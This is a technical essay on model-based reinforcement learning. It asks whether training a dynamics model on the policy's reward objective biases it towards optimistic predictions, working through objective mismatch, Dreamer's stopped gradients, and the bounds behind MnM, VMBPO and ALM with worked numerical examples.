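# Whether a dynamics model trained on the policy's own objective learns to flatter the policy

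## What it would mean for a model to flatter a policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it, as in a simulator. This costs less and is safer than practising on a real robot, but it helps only to the extent that the model behaves like the world. Most methods therefore train the model for accuracy alone. A smaller group trains both the model and the agent's behaviour towards the same goal of high reward. The worry is that this pushes the model to predict good outcomes whether or not they would really follow. Finding out whether that happens takes both mathematics and experiments.

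### States, policies and models

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard terms. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a next state, and a reward function assigns a number to the step. A policy gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole trajectory, with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ, just below 1, once more for each later step. At γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A value function gives a policy's expected return from a given state. A Q function also takes the first action as an input, and its outputs are called Q values.

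The real dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A dynamics model, q(s′ | s, a), is a learned approximation of p, which is unknown to the agent. It is usually a neural network. "World model" usually means a dynamics model plus the parts that compress observations, such as camera images, and predict rewards.

The usual way to train q is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network's weights to make the next states in a record of past transitions as probable as possible. For example, suppose a robot pushes a sticking door that opens half the time. A long record of pushes contains about as many openings as failures, so the likelihood is highest when the model gives opening a probability of 0.5.

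To measure how far a model's distribution q is from the real distribution p, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the door's true chance of opening is 0.5 and the model puts it at 0.9. Then, with natural logarithms, D(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Swapping p and q changes the result to D(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood minimises D(p‖q), which grows large when the model gives almost no probability to things that really happen. D(q‖p) grows large when the model generates things that hardly ever happen, so it is the natural penalty for wishful predictions.

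### Why anyone trains the model on the policy's objective

The motive for training a model on the policy's objective comes from evidence that a more accurate model does not necessarily lead to more reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data that covered the whole range of states, they found no clear relation between a model's likelihood and the reward that a controller earned by using it. They then took a cartpole model with which the controller earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, searching for changes that cut the reward without cutting the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The model is trained to increase likelihood and the policy to increase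 return, and progress on one need not help the other. This problem is now known by their name for it, objective mismatch. The most literal remedy is a joint objective, one quantity that model and policy are both trained to increase. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, built such a method using a quantity that they proved never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return.

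### Flattery and its look-alikes

If opening the door in the earlier example earns a reward of 10, a policy that always pushes actually earns 5 on average. A model that assigns probability q to the door opening predicts 10q. If training adjusts the model to raise that prediction, q rises until it reaches 1, because the prediction's slope in q is always 10 and recorded failures don't affect it.

With the data put back in, the objective is the predicted return, weighted by 0.1, plus the average log-likelihood: 0.1 × 10q + ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q). It is largest at q = 1/√2, about 0.71, so the model predicts a return of 7.1 for a policy that earns 5. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses an objective of this form, because an optimistic model can lead an agent to explore.

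J_p(π) is the real expected return of a policy π, and J_q(π) is the return that the model predicts. The model over-predicts when the gap J_q(π) − J_p(π) is positive, which can happen for many reasons. Flattery is the part of a positive gap that exists because the reward gradient reached the model. (The gradient of a quantity is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight in a network, and training moves the weights along it.) The word "flattery" is a metaphor, and the definition doesn't require the network to represent the policy or to aim at anything.

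A flattering model is not always harmful. If pushing the door is the best action anyway, the robot will push it whether the model forecasts a reward of 7.1 or the accurate 5. But if the robot could instead take a sure reward of 6, the flattering forecast would lead it to push the door, even though the sure reward is better.

The same gap can open in a model that never received a reward gradient. For example, if four doors are each worth 5, a model fitted to a short record might value them at 3, 4, 6 and 7. Its errors average zero, but a policy that maximises predicted return chooses the door valued at 7, where the gap is 2, about as large as before. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy gains predicted return from the model's errors. A policy can exploit flattering errors just as well as accidental ones, so we can't tell from exploitation alone where the errors came from.

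One-sided data can also make a model optimistic. If somebody keeps only the recordings of successful runs, the door opens on nearly every recorded push, and maximum likelihood produces an overly optimistic model even though its loss has no reward term. Milder versions arise without filtering. Lambert and colleagues point out that agents tend to collect data along paths towards the goal and leave much of the state space unexplored, where the network has to extrapolate.

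Self-collected data can also bias a model the other way, toward pessimism. Mete and colleagues revive an old result from control theory, which is that an agent that fits a model by likelihood and then acts on it can settle on a model whose best achievable reward is too low. This happens because the agent tries the actions it overrates and new data corrects its estimates, but it may never return to the actions it underrates. An ordinary fitted model may therefore not start out neutral, so a comparison has to measure its bias.

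### Raising the forecast or raising the real score

"Training the model for reward" can mean two procedures, which differ a good deal in how likely they are to produce flattery. One adjusts the model's weights to raise J_q(π), the return the model predicts. The other adjusts them to raise J_p(π), the return that the policy derived from the model earns in the real environment.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey examples of both in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In a method by Amos and Yarats, a planner searches the model for good actions, the agent carries them out, and the return from the true environment supplies the model's training signal. No term in this objective rewards optimistic predictions in themselves. Suppose the door's estimated chance of opening drifts up to 0.71 and the robot gives up its sure 6 for the push. Its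 true return drops to 5, so the training signal favors lowering the estimate. The model can still end up wrong wherever its mistakes leave the robot's choices unchanged, and some of those mistakes may be optimistic.

Many other methods put values into the model's loss in a harmless way. They penalise the squared difference between the value of the predicted next state and the value of the next state that occurred, so a prediction that is too good is penalised as much as one that is equally too bad. Flattery depends on whether the loss rewards accurate values or high ones.

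### The stopped gradient

Most world-model agents keep the reward gradient away from the model by design. A stopped gradient is an instruction to the training software not to let a given loss change a given set of weights. In the door example, the policy's loss can change how often the robot pushes, but it can't change the 0.5.

The Dreamer agents are the natural place to check because they are the usual reference point for this approach. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on drone flight, still uses DreamerV3 as its representative world-model agent. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version, in which each round of training has three separate updates. One fits the world model to recorded sequences. The other two use trajectories that the agent imagines inside the model, one to improve the policy and the other to fit the value function.

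This version shows why the wording "may not change" matters. Calculating how an action now affects value several steps later requires derivatives that run back through every predicted state in between, and therefore through the dynamics model. Policy training uses these derivatives to update only the policy's weights, while the world model stays fixed.

DreamerV2 kept the separation, and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) states that the gradients of the policy and value function therefore do not affect the world model's representations. On Atari games, DreamerV2 hardly needs derivatives through the model because it uses Reinforce, which makes sampled actions more or less likely depending on how well they turned out.

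*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists all the losses used to train DreamerV3's world model. The model has to reconstruct its inputs, predict rewards and predict whether the episode continues, and two KL terms tie its predicted representations to the ones it computes from real observations. None of these losses decreases simply because the model predicts a higher return. However, in their ablations, Hafner and colleagues treat gradients from reward and value prediction as part of what shapes the representations, so information about the task does get into the model. Those gradients push the model toward accurate predictions, although the value targets depend partly on imagined returns and so are less closely tied to data than the reward targets.

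Dreamer 4, the newest of the four, goes further by freezing the entire transformer, the large network that generates the imagined futures, and updating only small policy and value networks attached to it (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). According to a footnote, training the whole transformer at this stage takes more compute and brings small additional gains, provided that the dynamics and reward losses stay switched on "to preserve their functions". This is a small sign that practitioners expect a shared network to need those losses to preserve its predictions once the policy's loss can change it.

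Stopping the gradient from the policy's objective to the model rules out flattery by definition. It doesn't prevent effects that resemble flattery, because policy optimization still searches for errors in the model and the policy still determines which data the model gets next.

### What a test would have to measure

Checking the model's accuracy on held-out data is not enough to rule out flattery. The altered cartpole model of Lambert and colleagues would have passed such a check. A standard result that Wei and colleagues reproduce limits the gap between predicted and real return to √2 γ R_max √ε / (1 − γ)², plus a term for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Here R_max is the largest possible reward and ε bounds the average KL divergence between the real dynamics and the model. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a seemingly excellent ε of 0.01, the first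 term alone is about 1,400. No return in such a task can exceed 100, so the result doesn't rule out any amount of flattery, even when the model fits this well.

The direct test is to train two copies of a model from the same starting weights on the same recorded transitions, with the reward gradient reaching only one of them. The same fixed policy is then run in both copies and in the real environment. If the copy trained with the reward gradient predicts a higher return than the other copy does, and higher than the policy really earns, the excess is flattery. The comparison needs the real return because the copy without the reward gradient could be underestimating it, and a higher prediction could then be more accurate.

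| Measurement | Reward gradient reached the model | Policy found chance errors | One-sided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted minus real return in a single run | positive | positive | positive |
| Average value error on fresh transitions that the policy did not select | usually positive | near zero | positive |
| Predicted return once the reward gradient is blocked, with the same data and policy | falls | unchanged | unchanged |

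The middle row can be measured with what Wei and colleagues call model advantage. This is the average value of the next states the model predicts minus the value of the next state that actually followed, with the difference multiplied by the discount factor. A positive result means the model's dynamics are optimistic.

The comparison can be confounded if the two copies train their own policies and collect their own data, because differences in behaviour then mix with differences in the model. The predicted return also has to use the plain task reward. Some joint methods add a penalty for unrealistic transitions, and the penalised return can be below the real return even when the unpenalised return is far above it. Inflated Q values are even weaker evidence, because a Q function can overestimate returns through its own errors. Eysenbach and colleagues, for instance, observed very large Q values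 in MBPO, a rival method, and interpreted them as a sign of exploitation. Those Q values cannot be flattery, since MBPO fits its model by likelihood alone.

Published measurements of model exploitation are fairly scarce. Of the 20 core algorithms that Wei and colleagues compare, only six came with any, mostly of the accuracy of Q values.

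## The lower bound and the optimistic model that maximises it

The objective in Mismatched No More (MnM) never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return, however inaccurate the model is. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that the model that maximises this objective overstates the probability of good outcomes. An example with a single bet shows how these results, which seem to conflict, can both be true.

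Suppose an agent has to choose between a gamble that pays 10 or 1 with equal chance and a safe action that always pays 6. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so the safe action is better. The margin is small, and a model that puts the chance of getting 10 above 5/9 makes the gamble look better.

### What the theorem guarantees

For any policy π and any dynamics model q, the theorem states that

log J_p(π) ≥ E_q[ Σ γᵗ r̃ₜ ], with r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

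The left side is the logarithm of the real expected return. The right side is MnM's objective, an average over the trajectories that the policy produces inside the model. The reward at each step is the augmented reward r̃, which has three parts. The first is the logarithm of the task reward, so every reward must be positive. The second is the realism penalty, which compares the real probability of the transition with the probability the model gives it. If the model makes a transition twice as likely as it really is, the penalty is log(1/2), or −0.69. Transitions that the model makes too rare get a bonus, but they seldom occur inside the model. The penalty's average over the model's predictions is −D(q‖p), which is never positive. The third part is a constant that neither the model nor the policy can change.

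The theorem does not require q to be close to p. Unlike the standard result discussed earlier, MnM's bound has no separate term for model error, because the objective already penalises the errors. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier lower bounds either held only for models and policies near the current ones or could be computed only in environments small enough to list in a table. But p is unknown, so MnM has to estimate the realism penalty with a classifier, and the guarantee assumes that the classifier is perfect.

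The gamble has a single payoff R and no later steps to discount, so the bound shrinks to

log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[ log R + log(p/q) ].

### The proof

The proof first turns a discounted sum into a single reward. Imagine that an episode stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, and let H be the step at which it stops. The chance of stopping at step t is (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the average reward at the stopping step is (1 − γ) times the average discounted return. In logarithms,

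log J_p(π) = log E_H E_p[r_H] − log(1 − γ).

The next move brings in the model. An average over real trajectories equals an average over the model's trajectories, provided that each one counts p(τ)/q(τ) times, where τ stands for the whole trajectory. If the model produces some trajectory twice too often, each appearance counts half. (A model that leaves out something that really happens makes this average too small, which does no harm to a lower bound when rewards are positive.)

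Then comes Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the payoffs 10 and 1, the logarithm of the average is log 5.5, or 1.70, and the average of the logarithms is only 1.15. The proof applies the inequality twice, once to the average over stopping times and once to the average over trajectories:

log E_H E_q[(p/q) r_H] ≥ E_H E_q[ log p(τ) − log q(τ) + log r_H ].

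Most of log p(τ) − log q(τ) now cancels. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, the policy's actions and the transitions. The policy and the starting states are the same in the real world and in the model, so only the transition terms remain, and the difference is the sum of log p(s′ | s, a) − log q(s′ | s, a) over the steps up to H.

The proof ends by averaging over the random stopping time. The transition at step t counts whenever the episode lasts at least that long, which has probability γᵗ. The log reward at step t counts only if the episode stops exactly there, which has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. Collecting the terms gives the theorem.

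This also explains the odd-looking weights in the augmented reward. At γ = 0.99, a step's log reward has a hundredth of the weight of its realism penalty. A false transition affects every later reward, so it makes sense to weight its penalty more heavily than a single reward.

### Why the best model is optimistic

An accurate model of the gamble gives the 10 a probability of 0.5 and has no realism penalty. Its objective is therefore ½ log 10 + ½ log 1 = 1.15, which is the logarithm of 3.16. The gamble's expected value is 5.5, so the bound holds but is loose, and the entire gap comes from Jensen's inequality.

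Making the model optimistic tightens the bound. If the model moves a little probability from the reward of 1 to the reward of 10, the expected log reward rises in proportion to the shift. The realism penalty barely rises at first, because the KL divergence is at its minimum, and therefore flat, where the two distributions agree. A small enough shift towards the better outcome therefore always raises the expected log reward by more than it raises the penalty, so the accurate model can't maximise the bound when chance decides between outcomes of different value.

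To find where the shifting stops, take any score f attached to the outcomes. A line of algebra shows that

E_q[f] − D(q‖p) = log E_p[eᶠ] − D(q‖q*), where q* is proportional to p · eᶠ.

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = q*. So the model that maximises the bound multiplies the real probabilities by eᶠ and rescales them to add up to 1. In the gamble, f is log R, so eᶠ is R and the model weights each outcome by its payoff. The payoff of 10 gets probability 10/11, or 0.909, and the payoff of 1 gets 0.091.

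| Model's probability for the 10 | Predicted return, plain rewards | MnM objective | Objective converted back to a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 5.50 | 1.151 | 3.16 |
| 0.7 | 7.30 | 1.530 | 4.62 |
| 0.909 (best) | 9.18 | 1.705 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 1.609 | 5.00 |

The objective equals log 5.5 exactly at the best model. The augmented reward is log 10 + log(0.5/0.909) = 1.705 for the 10 and log 1 + log(0.5/0.091) = 1.705 for the 1. Because these values are equal, averaging before or after taking the logarithm gives the same result, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality.

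The agent's choice depends on which rewards it uses inside this model. With the original rewards, the gamble looks worth 9.18, so the agent prefers it to the safe 6 and loses half a point on average. With augmented rewards, the gamble is worth log 5.5 = 1.705 and the safe action log 6 = 1.792, so the agent correctly chooses the safe action. Eysenbach and colleagues say that, in general, their optimistic dynamics overestimate the return under the original rewards and give a valid lower bound under the augmented ones.

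So the model can still flatter the policy, and the excess of 3.68 in the plain forecast is flattery in the sense defined earlier. The proof guarantees only that the augmented rewards fully offset this flattery.

To understand the best model, suppose that each run succeeds with a probability proportional to its return. Among successful runs of the gamble, ten in eleven would then have paid 10. MnM's ideal model is therefore the one that maximum likelihood would learn from filtered recordings, if each run were kept with a probability proportional to its return. The filtering described earlier, which keeps only the successful door openings, is an extreme case.

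When the best model weights outcomes by return, its plain forecast exceeds the real average by the variance of the return divided by its mean. For the gamble, the excess is 20.25/5.5 = 3.68. If a policy's returns barely vary, the forecast is almost accurate.

Weighting by return also leaves impossible outcomes at probability zero. In a deterministic world, where each action has one possible result, the model that maximises the bound is therefore exactly the true one. This limits how much the model can flatter the policy, but only weakly when rare outcomes have large returns. For example, a lottery that pays 1,000 once in a thousand draws and 1 otherwise is worth about 2 per draw, but the best model gives the prize a probability of about one half and predicts an average payout of about 500.

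The amount of optimism also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Doubling every payoff leaves the best model unchanged. Adding 100 to every payoff changes no decision, but the model now weights the two outcomes by 110 and 101 instead of 10 and 1, and the probability of the better outcome drops from 0.909 to 0.52.

### From one transition to whole trajectories

In a task with many steps, MnM has to choose a distribution over next states for each state and action. The parts of the objective that depend on the next state s′ are the realism penalty and γV(s′), where V is the expected sum of augmented rewards from s′ onwards. By the identity above, the best model is

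q(s′ | s, a) proportional to p(s′ | s, a) · exp(γV(s′)).

(The training loss in the main text omits this γ, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.) Since V adds up log rewards, the exponential roughly turns them back into rewards, and the tilt stays moderate.

Eysenbach and colleagues give a different formula for whole trajectories, in which the best model assigns each trajectory τ a probability of p(τ)R(τ) divided by the real expected return. This is the rule from the gamble, applied to whole trajectories. They say this model maximises the bound stated above, but the proof in the appendix they cite is for a different, tighter bound.

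The two optima can differ noticeably. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a coin toss decides between two streams of reward. The lucky stream gives 10 once and then 1 at every later step, for a return of 10 + 9 = 19. The unlucky one gives 1 at every step, for a return of 10. If the toss yields almost no reward, the trajectory formula assigns the lucky stream a probability of 19/29, or 0.66, while the model that maximises the simple bound assigns it only 0.55. Both are optimistic, but the trajectory formula does not exactly describe the model that maximises MnM's own objective. The two optima agree in the one-payoff gamble because there is nothing to discount.

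The difference comes from the random stopping time, the first place where the proof used Jensen's inequality. Even with a perfect model and no chance involved, the simple bound for the lucky stream is 2.53, the logarithm of 12.6, although the stream's return is 19. No change to the model can close this gap, which can lead the agent to a worse policy. A stream with a constant reward of 1.5 has a return of only 15, but the bound is exact for constant rewards, so an agent that maximises the bound chooses this stream over the lucky one.

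The tighter bound removes the loss by learning the discount as well. It replaces the fixed stopping probabilities (1 − γ)γᵗ with adjustable ones and penalises moving them from the fixed values. The best choice scales each stopping probability in proportion to the reward at that step. For the lucky stream, the probability of stopping at the first step rises from 0.1 to 10/19, and the bound becomes exactly log 19. With the optimal discount, the objective reduces to E_q[log R(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ)]. This is the same problem as the gamble, with trajectories as the outcomes, so the solution is p(τ)R(τ), rescaled, and the maximum equals the logarithm of the real expected return. In the formal statement the discount depends only on time, but the optimal discount in the proof also depends on the trajectory.

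Reaching that optimum requires a model whose predictions depend on earlier rewards. Suppose the agent plays the gamble twice, with no discounting. If the first round paid 10, the possible totals are 20 and 11, and the best model gives a second win a probability of 20/31, or about 0.65. If the first round paid 1, the possible totals are 11 and 2, and the probability is 11/13, or about 0.85. These probabilities differ even though the two rounds are really independent. An ordinary dynamics model can't produce both, because it predicts from only the current state and action. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that networks with memory might help, but they had no algorithm for the tighter bound.

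Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Simplifying Model-Based RL*, extended the argument to agents that compress their observations. In their method, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), an encoder turns each observation into a compact representation, a latent model predicts the next representation, and the policy acts on representations alone. The realism penalty becomes log e(z′ | s′) − log m(z′ | z, a), which compares the encoder's representation of the next observation with the latent model's prediction of it. The objective covers only K imagined steps, then adds γᴷ times the logarithm of the policy's true Q value. For every K, the exponential of this objective, divided by 1 − γ, is at most the real expected return. Longer rollouts make the bound looser, and MnM is the special case with endless rollouts and no compression. The optimum is again optimistic. For an episode that stops at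 step H, it weights each trajectory by the reward at H, and with a learned discount the bound becomes exact. That result assumes that the whole trajectory distribution can be chosen freely. ALM's formulation keeps the real transitions between observations and learns only how representations follow one another, so in general it can't reach this optimum. The version that Ghugare and colleagues ran also departs from the theory and loses the guarantee.

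### The same penalty without the logarithm

The logarithm of the reward looks like a technicality, but an earlier joint method shows what happens without it. Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, proposed a method known as VMBPO, which maximises

η E_q[R] − D(q‖p_π).

Here p_π is the distribution of real trajectories under a baseline policy π, and the temperature η sets the weight of reward relative to realism. The algorithm alternates between searching for a better combination of policy and dynamics, with the baseline held fixed, and moving the baseline towards the policy it found. The penalty for unrealistic transitions is the same as in MnM, and only the reward enters differently, as a plain number.

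The identity from the gamble applies with f = ηR. The model that maximises the objective weights outcomes by e^(ηR), and the maximum is log E_p[e^(ηR)]. For a single transition, Chow and colleagues derive the corresponding rule, q proportional to p · exp(V), where V is now measured in plain reward.

At η = 1, the best VMBPO model gives the 10 a probability of 0.9999. The objective is log(½e¹⁰ + ½e¹) = 9.31 for the gamble and 6 for the safe action, so the gamble scores higher even with the realism penalty included. The penalty is too small to matter because a model can at most double the probability of an outcome that really happens half the time. This limits the penalty to log 2, or 0.69, while the gamble's two rewards differ by 9. VMBPO then updates the policy by multiplying each action's probability by the exponential of its value. If the baseline chose each action half the time, a single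 update would raise the gamble's share to 96%.

A lower temperature gives the penalty more weight. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that, for small η, VMBPO's target divided by η is approximately the expected return plus η/2 times the variance of the return. The gamble's mean is half a point below the safe payoff and its variance is 20.25, so by this approximation the two actions tie near η = 0.05, which the exact calculation confirms. VMBPO chooses the safe action below that value and the gamble above it, where the variance term outweighs the lower mean. The right temperature therefore depends on the size of the rewards. In MnM, by contrast, multiplying all rewards by a constant changes neither the model nor the choice.

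Chow and colleagues describe VMBPO's objective as a lower bound, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on expected return. They are comparing it with different quantities. For every model, the objective is at most log E_p[e^(ηR)], the logarithm of the expected exponentiated return. By Jensen's inequality, that logarithm is at least η times the expected return, and it is strictly greater unless every trajectory has the same return. If the model is accurate and the policy is the baseline, the penalty is zero and the objective equals η times the expected return, which is 5.5 for the gamble at η = 1. Any model that scores higher therefore puts the objective above the real value. Training pushes the objective up towards log E_p[e^(ηR)], which is 9.31 for the gamble, and the bound that Chow and colleagues proved does not keep it near 5.5. In a small gridworld, Eysenbach and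 colleagues observed that VMBPO's objective overestimated the return, while MnM's stayed below the logarithm of the real return.

VMBPO fits its model to recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, but it makes the model optimistic by giving each transition a weight that grows exponentially with how good the outcome was. With ideal weights at η = 1, a recorded win in the gamble counts about 2.0 times and a recorded loss about 0.0002 times, so losses have almost no influence on the fit.

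This weighting cannot distort outcome probabilities in a deterministic environment, so a deterministic benchmark is unlikely to reveal a preference for risky outcomes. That may partly explain why VMBPO did well in Chow and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running robot with deterministic dynamics, it reached an average return of 10,712, against 10,652 for the likelihood-trained MBPO.

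### An earlier warning from control as inference

VMBPO's behaviour was predictable from a tutorial published two years earlier. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how to treat choosing actions as statistical inference. Each step gets an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether the agent acted optimally, and the probability of "yes" is the exponential of the reward. (Rewards must be below zero, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant.) One then assumes that the answer was "yes" at every step and infers what the agent did. Under this assumption, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its real probability times the exponential of its total reward. This distribution, which is derived without any learning, is VMBPO's optimum at η = 1.

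In a deterministic world the inferred actions are sensible. When chance plays a part, the assumption of success also changes the inferred dynamics, because part of the explanation for a good result may be luck. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E_p[exp V(s′)],

in which a single excellent outcome can outweigh other outcomes that are likelier and very bad. Levine concludes that the resulting policy is optimistic and seeks risk. The inference, on this account, amounts to letting the agent control the dynamics as well as its actions, at a price for departing from the truth. An agent with even a little of that control would use it to remove the unlikely disasters from risky actions.

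The realism penalty for removing a rare disaster is very small. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 6.5 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. Its average reward is 5.4, less than the safe action's 6. But the formula gives it a value of 6.49, because the penalty for removing the disaster is only about 0.01.

Levine's remedy is to fix the dynamics to the real ones and let the inference change only the policy. The value of an action then uses the ordinary average of V(s′), and the gamble is worth 5.5 again. Agents that stop the reward gradient before it reaches the model follow the same principle, but use a model fitted to data in place of the real dynamics. Chow and colleagues note that an earlier method, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, sets the dynamics to the real ones and so has no model to train the policy in. They let the dynamics vary so that their agent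 could learn mostly from simulated experience.

MnM, which Levine co-wrote, corrects the problem differently, by letting the dynamics become optimistic but taking the logarithm of the reward, so that the exaggeration and the penalty for it cancel at the optimum. Both remedies lead the agent to choose the safe option in the gamble, but Levine's uses the true probability of 0.5 for the reward of 10, while MnM's model still puts it at 0.909.

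## When the guarantee fails or says less than it seems to

MnM's guarantee depends on an exact realism penalty, and a classifier that slightly overestimates realism is enough to break it. Even with an exact penalty, the bound can be far below the real return, and it doesn't cover the model's other predictions. Unless credited to a paper, the worked numbers below are new illustrations calculated from the published formulas.

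### Small errors in the penalty add up

MnM trains its classifier C on equal numbers of real and model-generated transitions. If C outputs the correct probability that a transition is real, then log C − log(1 − C) equals the realism penalty, log(p/q). Eysenbach and colleagues call this classifier term the main limitation of their work.

Suppose the estimate is too high by ε at every step. The objective adds up the discounted errors, so it rises by ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the total is 5. The objective is a logarithm, so this corresponds to overstating the return by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. A classifier makes an error as small as 0.05 when it outputs 0.5125 instead of the correct 0.5.

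Classifier errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the model can raise the objective by making overrated transitions more likely. Suppose the errors are normally distributed over real transitions, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.22. By the identity from the proof, the best model multiplies each real probability by the exponential of the error there, in addition to its usual tilt towards high value. Under the new probabilities, the average error rises from zero to the variance, 0.22², which is about 0.05. Half of this offsets the real penalty for the shift, and the other half raises the maximum of the objective by 2.5 log units at γ = 0.99. The policy adds to the problem by choosing actions that lead to overrated transitions.

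That calculation covers transitions that really occur. For an impossible transition, the correct penalty is infinite but a network's output is always finite, so the error has no limit. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) discusses the same kind of classifier in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network generates samples and another learns to tell them from real data. It warns that deep networks tend to extrapolate to extreme confidence, especially on inputs built to fool them. MnM's model builds such inputs, since part of its loss rewards it for raising the classifier's score. The classifier also trains only on transitions that start from recorded states and actions, while the bound averages over whole imagined trajectories, which can soon move away from the recorded states.

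Continuing to train the classifier helps, because once the model exploits an overrated transition, that transition enters the classifier's training data with the label "model-made", and its score falls. But experience with GANs suggests that this may not be enough. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes a common failure in which all the generator's outputs move towards a single point that the classifier currently overrates. The classifier then learns to reject that point, the generator moves to another, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

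ALM handles this better because it applies the penalty for only K imagined steps and then relies on a Q function. With K = 3, an error of 0.05 per step adds at most 0.15 log units, a factor of 1.16 instead of 148. This makes ALM depend more on the Q function, which Ghugare and colleagues describe as biased and difficult to learn. They also found that ALM still performed well when they restricted its classifier to a linear function. That is reassuring about the policies, but those runs gave the classifier a tenth of its theoretical weight, and good policies don't show that the objective stayed below the return.

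### Label smoothing puts a price on the impossible

Label smoothing is a common way to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. It replaces the targets of 1 for "real" and 0 for "fake" with less extreme numbers. Eysenbach and colleagues used it in their robotics experiments, where they kept the target for real transitions at 1 and raised the one for model-made transitions from 0 to 0.1.

To find the effect, let α be the target for real transitions and β the target for model-made ones. For a transition with real probability p and model probability q, the classifier maximises

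p[α log C + (1 − α) log(1 − C)] + q[β log C + (1 − β) log(1 − C)].

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

C = (αp + βq)/(p + q), and so C/(1 − C) = (αp + βq)/((1 − α)p + (1 − β)q).

Without smoothing, α is 1 and β is 0, and the ratio is p/q, the correct value. With β = 0.1, it becomes (p/q + 0.1)/0.9. For an impossible transition, p is zero, so the penalty is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, when it should be infinite.

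| Real probability divided by model probability | Exact penalty | Smoothing of 0.1 on model-made examples | Smoothing of 0.1 on real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.41 | −0.85 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.50 | −2.42 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.10 | −4.71 |
| 0 | minus infinity | −2.20 | minus infinity |

The estimate in the third column is above the exact penalty in every row. Even a perfect model gets a bonus of 0.20 per step, which adds up to 20 log units at γ = 0.99. So with this smoothing, the full MnM objective would lose its guarantee even if the classifier learned its targets perfectly. In the last column, where the smoothing is on the real examples, the estimate is below the exact penalty in every row, so the bound is looser but still holds.

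The cap affects what the model learns, although a bonus that is the same for every transition does not. In a deterministic world, the exact penalty would rule out any invented outcome. With the cap, a truthful model can lower its loss by moving some probability to an impossible next state if that state's value exceeds the true one's by more than 2.4, the difference between +0.20 and −2.20. If the values differ by 3, alternating updates of the model and classifier balance only when the model gives the impossible state a probability of 48%. In MnM itself, values are averages of log rewards, so a difference of 2.4 means rewards about eleven times as high from then on, which may be rare. The robotics version, MnM-approx, adds up plain rewards, so 2.4 can be less than the reward for a single step.

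Eysenbach and colleagues cite Salimans and colleagues for their smoothing, but Salimans and colleagues advise the reverse and smooth only the real labels. They explain that if the fake labels are above zero, training doesn't push samples in places with almost no real data closer to the data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* likewise warns that a generator trained this way may learn to imitate its own earlier mistakes. The description of MnM may have the two labels the wrong way round, in which case the last column of the table applies and the problem disappears.

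A cap can be useful, though. In one gridworld (a small maze of squares), Eysenbach and colleagues calculated the classifier exactly, and some penalties became infinite because a deliberately coarse model gave some probability to moves that are impossible in the maze. They point out that this doesn't contradict the theory, since the best policy would never visit those squares, but it did make the optimisation difficult, so they applied smoothing of 0.7. If they divided it evenly between the two kinds of label, the penalty for an impossible move was only log(0.35/0.65), or −0.62.

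*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) partly defends smoothing the fake labels, arguing that the harm appears when the generator minimises log(1 − C) and disappears when it maximises log C. MnM's model maximises log C − log(1 − C), which has the same slope in the classifier's logit everywhere, so its training signal doesn't fade when the classifier is confident. But this doesn't remove the cap. Wherever p is zero, the ideal smoothed classifier gives the same output, so the penalty has no slope to lead the model back to the data, while the value term still has a slope towards higher value.

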